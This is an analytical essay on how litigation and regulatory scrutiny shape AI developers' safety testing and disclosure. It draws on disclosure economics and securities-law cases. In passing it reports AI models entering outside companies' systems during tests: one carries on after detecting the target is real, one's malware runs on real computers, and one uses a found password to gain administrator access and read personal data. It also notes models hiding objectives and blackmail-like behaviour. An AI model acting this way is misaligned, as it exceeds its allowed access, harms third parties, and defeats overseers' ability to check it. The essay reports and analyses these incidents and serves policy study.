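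OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to press reports summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether any victims were in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says they could start that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but it may have trouble doing so here because the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers tests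 of unreleased models. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

### Anthropic compared with Google

Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Anthropic and Google allow an unusually close comparison, because each had a model that entered the systems of three outside organisations in tests that involved Irregular. Anthropic published a long account within a week of finding out. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, when a newspaper already had the story. By December the Commission was preparing to investigate Anthropic formally, according to Bloomberg, which reported no such plan for Google.

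This may be because Anthropic's incidents were worse, though it looks like a penalty for candour. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model detected that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on, and a malicious program that its Mythos 5 model published ran on 15 real computers. Gemini stopped as soon as it detected that its targets were real, according to Sabin. A regulator with limited staff could sensibly begin with Anthropic.

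Outsiders know these things about Claude mainly because Anthropic published them. Google hasn't published as much detail, so outsiders can't easily check whether Gemini behaved better or Google only described it more briefly. A regulator can still reasonably investigate Anthropic, but one who ranks companies by how bad their published incidents look will tend to start with the ones that publish most.

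OpenAI is a weaker example of a company being punished for honesty. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and the attack itself was serious enough to justify an investigation. OpenAI also limited what it revealed. METR and its partner Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June, even though OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. These restrictions drew criticism too. Calvin praised their report but complained that it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

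A company can gain by staying silent about an intrusion, because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that successfully hides one from a company that never had any. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from tests, KQED asked how often this had happened at companies that had disclosed nothing. It named several, including Meta and Google, which both turned out to have had incidents. Whether the others had any is still unknown.

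Staying silent about an incident is risky for a developer when others know part of what happened. Hugging Face caught its intruder, Irregular knew about incidents at several developers, and reporters exposed the German and Google cases. But the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and they might never have found out without OpenAI's post and Anthropic's search. Their case is the best argument for encouraging such posts, but it also shows that some developers would risk little by not writing them.

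The Commission could reduce this advantage by questioning companies regardless of whether they have reported problems, and it may have started to. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one subject was whether those models run in secure environments.

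## Why hostile readers may change what a developer tests and publishes

A developer that compared how regulators treated Anthropic and Google could conclude that candour puts a company at a disadvantage. But silence has disadvantages too, and economists have studied how sellers choose between disclosure and silence since about 1980. Their models are mostly about ordinary products, but they are useful here because they separate two decisions that are easy to confuse, whether to publish what you know and whether to find out in the first place.

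### When silence looks like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why a seller might publish embarrassing facts even if no law required it. Suppose many developers each sell a model, and the models' quality is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers pay what they think a model is worth. If nobody publishes anything, buyers assume every model is average and pay 0.5.

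Suppose models' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay the average, 0.5, when a developer publishes nothing. Every developer whose model is worth more than 0.5 then gains by publishing. Buyers can infer that the remaining silent developers have models worth less than 0.5, so they pay those developers only 0.25, the average for that group. Developers with models worth between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing too, and this continues until only the developer with the worst model has nothing to gain. Economists call the process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, hostile readers would do little to reduce disclosure, because a developer that stopped publishing would lose its customers' trust.

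Unravelling stops early if publishing is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Let c be the cost of publishing, for example the extra legal bills and settlements that a candid system card brings. A developer with quality q now gets q − c if it publishes. Suppose everyone below some threshold t stays silent. The silent models are worth t/2 on average, so buyers pay t/2 for each. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

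t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If the cost c is 0.1, the worst 20 percent of developers stay silent. At 0.25 the worst half do, and at 0.5 nobody publishes. The silent share rises twice as fast as c because silence reflects less badly on a developer when better developers are also silent.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs everyone the same amount, but a lawsuit hurts a developer with bad results more than one with good results. The equation still holds if c is the cost to the developer at the threshold between publishing and staying silent. How many developers stay silent therefore depends on what publishing costs a developer with middling results, and much less on the ruinous lawsuit that the developer with the worst results might face.

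Better tests have two opposite effects on disclosure. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later finding by Verrecchia that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then does them more damage. But a precise test result is also better evidence for a plaintiff, which raises c.

### Developers that have never tested

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that every seller knows how good its product is. A developer knows only if it has tested, and outsiders often can't tell whether it has. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that this uncertainty alone can stop the unravelling, even if publishing is free, because a firm with bad results can stay silent and look like a firm that never tested. In the example above, if half of the developers had never tested, a developer that had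 tested would keep quiet about any quality below about 0.41, the average quality of all silent developers.

The chance to hide bad results also makes testing more attractive. A firm that must publish whatever it finds will lose sales if the results are bad, while a firm that may keep quiet loses only what it spent on the test. Firms in the model therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary, though customers hear only the good news. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public.

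This supports secrecy less strongly than it may seem. Shavell's earlier model, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), showed that it was desirable to make sellers disclose, though he thought buyers might need the freedom to keep quiet. On the other hand, firms in the 2010 model never repair a product after testing it, because they decide how careful to be before they see the result. AI developers test largely to find faults they can fix. If they do fix them, private testing is worth more to the public than the model implies.

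Polinsky and Shavell also considered liability, but in their model a firm's test results don't affect whether it loses in court. A developer sued by a bereaved family may worry mainly that its test results will make it more likely to lose.

### Punishing those who look

The law professor Jennifer Arlen examined a similar worry in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), arguing that a company that monitors its employees for lawbreaking may pay more in fines. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example. Without monitoring, employees commit five offences and the government detects one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, they commit only three, but the company's records help the government detect half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Raising the amount of each fine makes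 the problem worse because the company expects to pay more fines when it monitors.

A developer deciding whether to test a model can face the same problem. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the model has a serious flaw. If the developer doesn't test, it can expect a flaw to cost it 50 in damages. A test costs 2 and lets the developer fix part of the problem, which reduces the damages to 20. But the test also creates a written record that plaintiffs can quote, and this multiplies the damages by m. The expected costs are:

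- without a test, 0.2 × 50 = 10
- with a test, 2 + 0.2 × 20 × m = 2 + 4m

If the record makes no difference in court, m is 1 and testing saves the developer 4. If m is 2, the developer breaks even. If m is 3, the developer's total expected cost is 14 with testing and 10 without, so it is better off not testing. The test is equally useful to the public in all three cases, because it prevents expected harm of 6 at a cost of 2.

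Raising damages for all developers would do little to encourage testing. If courts doubled every award, not testing would cost 20 and testing would cost 2 + 8m, so testing would be cheaper only if m was below 2.25. Even larger awards would never raise that limit above 2.5. If courts doubled damages only for developers that had failed to test, not testing would cost 20 but testing would still cost 2 + 4m, so the limit would rise to 4.5.

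Arlen and Kraakman propose a similar remedy, with high penalties that are reduced for companies that monitor and report properly. But a court has to decide what counts as proper. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require mattress makers to test their products against a flame for 30 minutes, but don't require longer tests or tests for toxic smoke. If a court had accepted single-prompt tests as sufficient for a chatbot, a developer would have had little legal reason to test long conversations. Arlen and Kraakman reply that even a badly defined duty produces some monitoring, whereas ordinary liability may produce none.

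The value of m will vary a lot between cases. It can be below 1, since a record of testing and repair may help the defence, as OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors did in *Walters*. It is probably highest when a developer finds a flaw, writes it down and releases the model anyway. It should be lower when the plaintiff already has chat logs that prove the failure.

### Fix, stay silent, write vaguely or stop looking

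A developer that expects hostile readers can respond in four main ways. Outsiders can look for signs of each, but none of the signs is conclusive.

| Response | What outsiders might see | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaw | Better scores on an unchanged test, and fewer failures in real use | The developer trained the model to pass the test (if only the scores improve) |
| Stay silent | A result that appeared in earlier system cards disappears, then turns up in discovery | The test had stopped being informative |
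| Write vaguely | General descriptions replace counts and examples | The developer wanted a shorter card |
| Stop looking | Even the internal records contain no test of an obvious danger | The testers ran out of time before the launch |

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the same legal pressure can lead companies either to fix dangers or to hide them. A company that ignores a written warning in its files may lose in court, so it has a reason to act on the warning. *The 6D effect*, an online post, claims that a single email can make a company much more cautious. But where no law requires such records, companies have a reason not to create them. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company.

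They propose making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare one developer's records with those of its peers. A thin record would then count against the developer, much like the doubled damages in the example. But a legal duty alone isn't enough. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, models firms that weigh the benefit of breaking a disclosure rule against the penalty. Under SB 53, a developer might find it cheaper to risk the fine than to publish a result that could raise a settlement by far more.

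A developer worried about discovery can't just leave its results unpublished. It has to change what its staff write down.

The best evidence of how companies change what they record when they expect hostile readers comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on interviews with more than sixty people, including 23 lawyers who manage companies' responses to hacking. About half of the lawyers routinely told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers who allowed a report edited it closely. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and another investigator spent two or three days arguing over whether to call a server vulnerable.

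Several lawyers blamed the decline in written reports on 2020 court rulings that had given plaintiffs access to them. One estimated that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the *Capital One* ruling and at most a quarter did afterward. This is one person's estimate, but the timing suggests that lawyers were reacting to the legal risk rather than acting on a long-standing dislike of reports.

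The vagueness made repairs harder. Investigators had to pass on complicated technical advice by word of mouth, sometimes through lawyers who got it wrong, and the companies' own engineers had no document to show managers when asking for money. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a written report if the company had good defences, so anyone who later read only those reports would overestimate companies' defences.

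Most of this happened after a break-in, when a lawsuit was already likely. Safety testing before a model's release is more like the security checks companies run before any attack. Most of the people interviewed thought that fear of lawsuits could discourage those checks in theory but seldom did in practice, because the benefits of finding a weakness early far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers disagreed. Even where companies kept testing, lawyers toned down the results. One lawyer received an assessment so full of red warnings that it was "a plaintiff's dream", and told the investigators to leave it as a draft.

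The testing example can produce the same pattern. If m is 3, a full test costs the developer 14 and no test costs 10. Suppose vaguer notes reduce m to 1.5, but engineers learn less from them and can cut the damages only to 25. The expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × 25 × 1.5 = 9.5, the lowest of the three. The developer still tests but fixes less than it could have.

AI developers are getting similar legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, of a law firm that specialises in AI, suggest running one set of tests for business purposes and a separate set directed by lawyers, so that the results of the second might count as confidential legal advice. They write that the safest course is to publish nothing based on the lawyers' tests, or to keep anything published "as minimal and high-level as possible", because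 even a summary might oblige the developer to hand over the rest. They also recommend showing the results to as few employees as possible, which could keep the results from engineers who would find them useful. They concede that no court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI, and that plaintiffs could still question employees about the facts.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is "no reason to think" that AI will avoid the habits of cybersecurity lawyers. This is a prediction, and developers may not follow their lawyers' advice. Developers also have motives other than legal risk for keeping quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that they may be reluctant to report tests that point to weak safeguards, and a developer could fear for its reputation even if nobody could sue it.

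The hardest effect to show is that a developer has stopped looking for problems, because a test that was never run leaves no results. The lawyers' advice to Idaho to halt testing during a lawsuit is a rare documented example. Commercial pressure can also limit testing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be searching for as many failures as possible. Such a developer would run narrow tests even if no plaintiff ever read the results. To attribute narrow testing to hostile readers, an outsider would need further evidence, such as a lawyer's instruction or a drop in testing soon after a lawsuit.

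### How AI developers differ from the firms in the models

The weakest assumption is that buyers notice when a company doesn't disclose safety information and pay less as a result. Few people check a system card before asking a chatbot for advice, and people download many popular Hugging Face models whose cards have no safety section. Withholding information isn't always a sign of poor quality either. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes studies in which the top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them.

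Large companies and governments may read more carefully. *Operational Agency* (2026) claims that technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to win customers, though it cites only a news article. If that is right, publishing brings in some money as well as lawsuits, and c is smaller than one would estimate from the legal bills alone. But a company can advertise its safeguards without publishing its failures.

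Buyers also have little reason to care about harm to other people. Hugging Face had no say in the test that led OpenAI's models to attack it, and someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails loses nothing from such an attack. A developer can therefore stay silent about dangers to outsiders without the price of its model falling much.

In the models, buyers can also trust what a firm publishes and compare it with what its rivals publish. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a respected independent body could confirm the results. AI developers mostly design and mark their own tests, so a customer can't easily tell whether a worse score means a worse AI model or a harder test.

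Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each firm sells a different product, so one firm's results reveal nothing about another's, but chatbots share many faults. When OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, every rival learned to look for that fault in its own model, but only OpenAI had given plaintiffs an admission. Each developer would therefore prefer that another publish first.

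The firms in these models decide once whether to publish, but AI developers issue a new card with almost every major release, which makes silence harder. If OpenAI dropped its self-harm scores, anyone could compare the new card with the old one, and watchdogs like the Midas Project and plaintiffs' lawyers are the most likely to do so. Hostile readers can therefore make it riskier to withhold results as well as to publish them, at least for tests that a developer has already begun to publish. They can do much less about a test that the developer has never mentioned.

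Developers also have to test their models to make them work. A company that stopped checking whether its coding model wrote working code would soon lose customers. Fear of lawsuits is more likely to discourage tests for rare failures that most customers never see, such as bad advice to a suicidal user after hundreds of messages.

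## Securities disclosure: the rules and what studies of lawsuits found

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe what could go wrong, and since the 1930s shareholders have been able to sue if the description turns out to be false or incomplete. Economists have studied how companies changed what they published when suing became easier or harder. Their studies provide some evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose more or less, which theory leaves open. The same rules now apply directly to several large AI developers, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, SpaceX and, since it went public in November 2026, Anthropic.

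### What companies must tell investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The statement lists risk factors, the main things that could make the shares lose value. The company updates the list in later annual and quarterly reports.

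Investors have two main ways to sue. The first, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, covers only the registration statement. A buyer can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood, or left out something that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Damages are roughly how far the shares have fallen below the offering price, though the company can reduce them by proving that something else caused the fall.

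Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, covers misleading statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, wherever they appear, so an interview or a system card can qualify. But investors must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their losses. Since 1995 they have also had to set out facts that strongly suggest knowledge or recklessness before they can use discovery. Documents the company has already published are therefore even more useful to them than to a bereaved family.

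In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over a half-truth but not over a pure omission. The Court compared a half-truth to a child telling his parents he had dessert when he ate the whole cake, and a pure omission to the child telling them nothing. Publishing good test scores while withholding the bad ones is likewise a half-truth, so a developer that has never mentioned the tests is safer under this rule than one that publishes selectively.

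### Forecasts and opinions

By the 1990s, many companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast proved wrong. Congress responded in 1995 with a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a forecast from private lawsuits if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, investors lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Companies often use their risk factors as the warnings, so a long list of serious risks is useful to them.

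The safe harbour in the U.S. Code excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering". A parallel provision in the Code, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* (2014), also excludes IPOs and protects companies that already report to the SEC. Congress gave less protection to newcomers, whose forecasts are harder for investors to check.

A company selling shares for the first time can still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed. Under it, a forecast is not misleading if it comes with adequate warnings and the company did not intend to deceive. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes the doctrine as an important defence where the statutory one is unavailable, and notes that private companies can use it too. So a company preparing an IPO has good reason to warn investors at length. Neither defence covers a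 statement about the present or past, such as "This model passed our tests."

Much of what developers write about safety is opinion. The Supreme Court addressed opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case about a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can be misleading if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will assume the company asked a lawyer, so the company may be liable if it didn't. The company need not mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement.

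If a developer tells investors "We believe our models are unlikely to escape from test environments", they will similarly assume that somebody has checked. If the developer avoided the test to keep a bad result out of its files, investors could claim that the statement misled them. *Omnicare* therefore gives developers some reason to keep testing, even though hostile readers may use the results; to stop testing would be the worst response. It gives them no such reason if they express no opinion on the subject.

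### Warnings about things that have already happened

In March 2018 Google discovered a fault that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, to outside software developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the fault would probably attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors in its risk factors that privacy problems could damage the business, and in its reports of April and July 2018 it said these risks had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault that October. Investors sued, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case go ahead. It held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

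The same court went further in a case against Facebook. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper use of its users' data could harm its reputation and business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because the misuse had not yet harmed the business. The court ruled in 2023 that the warning could still be misleading, because Facebook had presented the misuse as only a possibility. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without a decision. Some other courts are more lenient and treat risk factors as statements only about the future.

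The Ninth Circuit's rule gives companies a reason to disclose incidents they would rather describe as hypothetical. It could apply to Gemini's intrusions into three companies, which Google took about seven weeks to confirm. If Alphabet had filed a report during those weeks that described such intrusions only as a possibility, investors could have cited the 2021 ruling against it. They would still have had to show that the intrusions mattered to the value of Alphabet's shares, which would have been hard for three tests that ended quickly.

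Companies can also easily satisfy the rule while disclosing little. A lawyer can change "our safeguards could fail" to "our safeguards have failed and could fail again" without saying which safeguards failed, when, or what happened.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk factors at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public and 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 pages in a filing of more than 250.

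Many of the warnings are ordinary ones about losing staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers. Others would be unusual in any other industry. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that is especially relevant to system cards. Anthropic said that some of its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

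Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from the Alphabet and Facebook cases. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, it described one incident in detail, in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It had already published an account of such incidents in July, so omitting them from the registration statement would have been risky and pointless.

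The warnings about politics also mix past and future. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that its policy positions and its executives' remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential politicians. It warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It said it might face investigations that similar rivals avoid, lose government contracts, or have more trouble getting visas for its staff. Anthropic did not name President Trump, who had mocked its chief executive in September. It expected to continue its political advocacy.

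Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that talking about AI safety could cost them money. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Four campaign groups quoted its risk factors in their lawsuit 17 days later. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers consider hostile readers a real risk, but much weaker evidence that the company will say less because of them. A lawyer drafting risk factors includes nearly every danger that a shareholder might later complain about, since leaving one out shortens the filing by only a sentence.

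The length of the list doesn't prove that Anthropic was candid. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, argues in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company played down the danger and tried to sound normal. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The main passage begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". This statement is true whatever Anthropic's managers think, so it would be hard to attack as a false opinion. An investor might argue under *Omnicare* that the passage is misleading, since Amodei has publicly put the chance of disaster as high as 25 percent. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed concerns inside the company and that anyone could look up Amodei's estimate.

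The warnings did not deter buyers. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, when the SEC declared the registration statement effective, Anthropic set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares. Trading began the next day, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the IPO as the largest on record. On 20 November the shares fell by more than 10 percent, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

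To recover damages for a fall like that, shareholders would need to find an important falsehood or omission, and Section 11 counts only losses below the $83 offering price. For 980 million shares, each dollar below $83 that a court blamed on a misstatement could add as much as $980 million in damages. By comparison, the maximum penalty for breaking California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation.

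### When a system card contradicts a filing

A safety statement can support a securities case even if the company didn't write it for investors. Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to get into the networks of the company's customers, including government agencies. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described to customers its password rules and its limits on who could use its systems. SolarWinds employees had described serious failures in both areas in internal messages.

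In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the fraud claim over the website statement go ahead. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too. He dismissed the claims over the company's risk factors, which warned of cyberattacks in stark terms, and over blog posts and press releases he considered too general to mislead anyone. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent. Still, Engelmayer's ruling suggests that a specific claim in a system card carries more legal risk than a general warning in a securities filing.

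Lawyers at Cooley, a firm that advises companies, call the wider problem "dual misrepresentation". *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) points out that AI laws now require developers to describe the same systems to several audiences. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, in addition to the public transparency report. If a developer tells investors something different, it could face one lawsuit under the AI law and another under securities law.

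Their main example is a lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Regulators required a full account, which reached the public only after California had suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found the gap large enough for investors to allege that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it.

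The judge also distinguished between two descriptions of the cars. "Fully driverless" meant only that nobody sat behind the wheel, which was true. An industry standard gives a technical definition of "Level 4 autonomy", so investors could test the claim against that definition.

A system card that contradicts a filing can help either side in a shareholder lawsuit. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model in long conversations before release, but the system card for one model shows that it skipped the test. Investors could quote the card as proof that the developer knew its statement was false. The developer would reply that the card was public, so the share price already reflected the truth. Courts accept this defence only if the truth was well known, and a paragraph deep inside a technical document might not be enough. But the defence isn't available for a result that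 the developer gave only to a regulator or kept in its files, so publishing a bad result is usually safer than hiding it when shareholders sue.

The card may instead be more reassuring than the registration statement, in which Anthropic told investors that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them. If Anthropic told customers that the same safeguards were reliable, shareholders would have little to complain about, because they had been warned. But other plaintiffs could use the registration statement as an admission, as a state attorney general might in a consumer-protection case.

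Pao and colleagues advise companies to send all statements about AI through one review, use each term consistently, and record the factual basis for a claim before making it, which should make the statements more accurate. They also suggest watching for words such as "all" and "fully", and preferring "plain, nontechnical language" that courts are less likely to measure against a definition. A developer could follow the advice on wording by removing the details that let outsiders check its claims. Courts encourage this because they usually treat a general boast about safety as puffery, too vague for an investor to rely on.

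Securities lawsuits about AI are still rare. Cornerstone Research counted 16 class actions in 2025, according to Pao and colleagues. That was up 7 percent from 2024 and 129 percent from 2023, which implies 15 lawsuits in 2024 and seven in 2023. The SEC may make such lawsuits harder to bring. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* that the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested shorter disclosures and a safe harbour for companies that don't report how highly publicised events affected them.

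### Early warnings of bad earnings

The best-known studies of lawsuits and disclosure concern company earnings. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner studied a random sample of 93 Nasdaq companies from 1981 to 1990. Managers gave investors advance notice of about 25 percent of the quarterly results that contained a large unpleasant surprise, but of fewer than 10 percent of other results. They tended to give good news as a figure for the year's earnings and bad news as a vague remark about the current quarter.

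Skinner thought that fear of lawsuits explained much of this. The longer a company withholds bad news, the more it may owe in damages. Suppose its shares sell for $100, but managers know of bad news that would reduce the price to $80. Investors buy a million shares a month and overpay by $20 on each, so each month of delay can add as much as $20 million to the damages. Waiting three months instead of one could raise them from $20 million to $60 million.

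*Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (Skinner, 1997) found that early warnings were more common in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that didn't. The warnings may not have caused the lawsuits, because very bad news makes managers more likely to warn investors and investors more likely to sue. Among the companies that investors sued, Skinner found some evidence that those that had disclosed earlier settled for less.

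Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu tried to separate these effects in *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (2005). They compared several dozen companies that investors had sued over earnings with similar companies that hadn't been sued. Because the risk of a lawsuit can affect disclosure as well as the reverse, they estimated two equations together, one predicting which companies would warn early and the other predicting which would be sued. With this method, they found no evidence that early warnings triggered lawsuits, and some evidence that the warnings deterred certain kinds. The sample was small, and the method depends on finding factors that affect disclosure but not lawsuits, a choice that can always be disputed.

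The 1997 result is a reason for caution when interpreting counts of AI lawsuits. OpenAI publishes a lot about safety and families often sue it, but it also has an enormous number of users, which could explain the lawsuits even if its disclosures don't contribute to them.

### What happened when the law changed

Later researchers looked for events that changed the threat of lawsuits for reasons unrelated to any one company's news. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson used one such event, the 1995 safe harbour, in a 2001 study of 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After Congress passed the law, more of these companies issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at higher risk of being sued. The researchers did not find that the extra forecasts were less accurate.

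*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), by Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, examines 827 class actions that shareholders filed over disclosure from 1996 to 2005. The companies published less after they were sued, even though the safe harbour protected their forecasts. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that companies that are sued learn to avoid statements for which they might later be held accountable.

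In 2018, Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang studied a different kind of lawsuit, the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues a company's directors on the company's behalf, often for mismanagement. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made these suits harder to bring by requiring the shareholder to ask the board to act first. The states did this in different years, so the researchers could compare companies in states that had changed the rule with those in states that hadn't yet. Where derivative suits became harder to bring, companies issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary announcements and wrote longer discussions of their results.

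So far the studies of legal changes favour the chilling effect, but two from 2019 suggest the opposite. Joel Houston and colleagues studied several legal changes that altered the threat of class actions for some companies but not others. The affected companies issued fewer forecasts when the threat fell and more when it rose. James Naughton and colleagues studied *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that investors could not sue under Rule 10b-5 over shares bought on foreign exchanges. After the ruling, foreign companies that also listed shares in the United States faced a smaller threat of lawsuits, and they gave investors less voluntary guidance.

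| Study | Legal event | Threat of lawsuits | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Congress protected forecasts | Fell | Rose |
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Shareholders sued the company | Rose | Fell |
| Bourveau and colleagues | States restricted derivative suits | Fell | Rose |
| Houston and colleagues | Rules on class actions changed | Rose or fell | Moved the same way |
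| Naughton and colleagues | The Supreme Court restricted claims over foreign shares | Fell | Fell |

### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because the lawsuits punish different things. In a class action over a fall in the share price, damages grow while the company stays silent, so a manager who fears one has a reason to speak early. In a derivative suit over mismanagement, damages don't grow this way, so speaking early saves the directors little and may give the shareholder something to quote. Bourveau and colleagues also found a larger effect at companies where lawsuits had been an important way to discipline managers. Those companies may have disclosed more to reassure shareholders who had lost that protection, rather than because they were no longer afraid to speak.

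The 1995 law made it safer for companies to make honest forecasts, but investors could still sue if a company hid bad news. The Supreme Court's *Morrison* ruling removed many lawsuits altogether, so affected companies had less to fear whether they spoke or stayed silent. It makes sense that companies said more after the law and less after the ruling. A legislature that wanted candid safety reports would do better to protect statements in those reports, as Congress did with forecasts, than to grant a general immunity that would also protect developers that reported nothing.

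Fear of a lawsuit should also affect good and bad news differently, discouraging a manager from promising record profits but encouraging the same manager to admit that sales have collapsed. A study that counts good and bad forecasts together could therefore find either an increase or a decrease. For a user of AI, one honest account of a failure may be far more useful than ten announcements of new safeguards.

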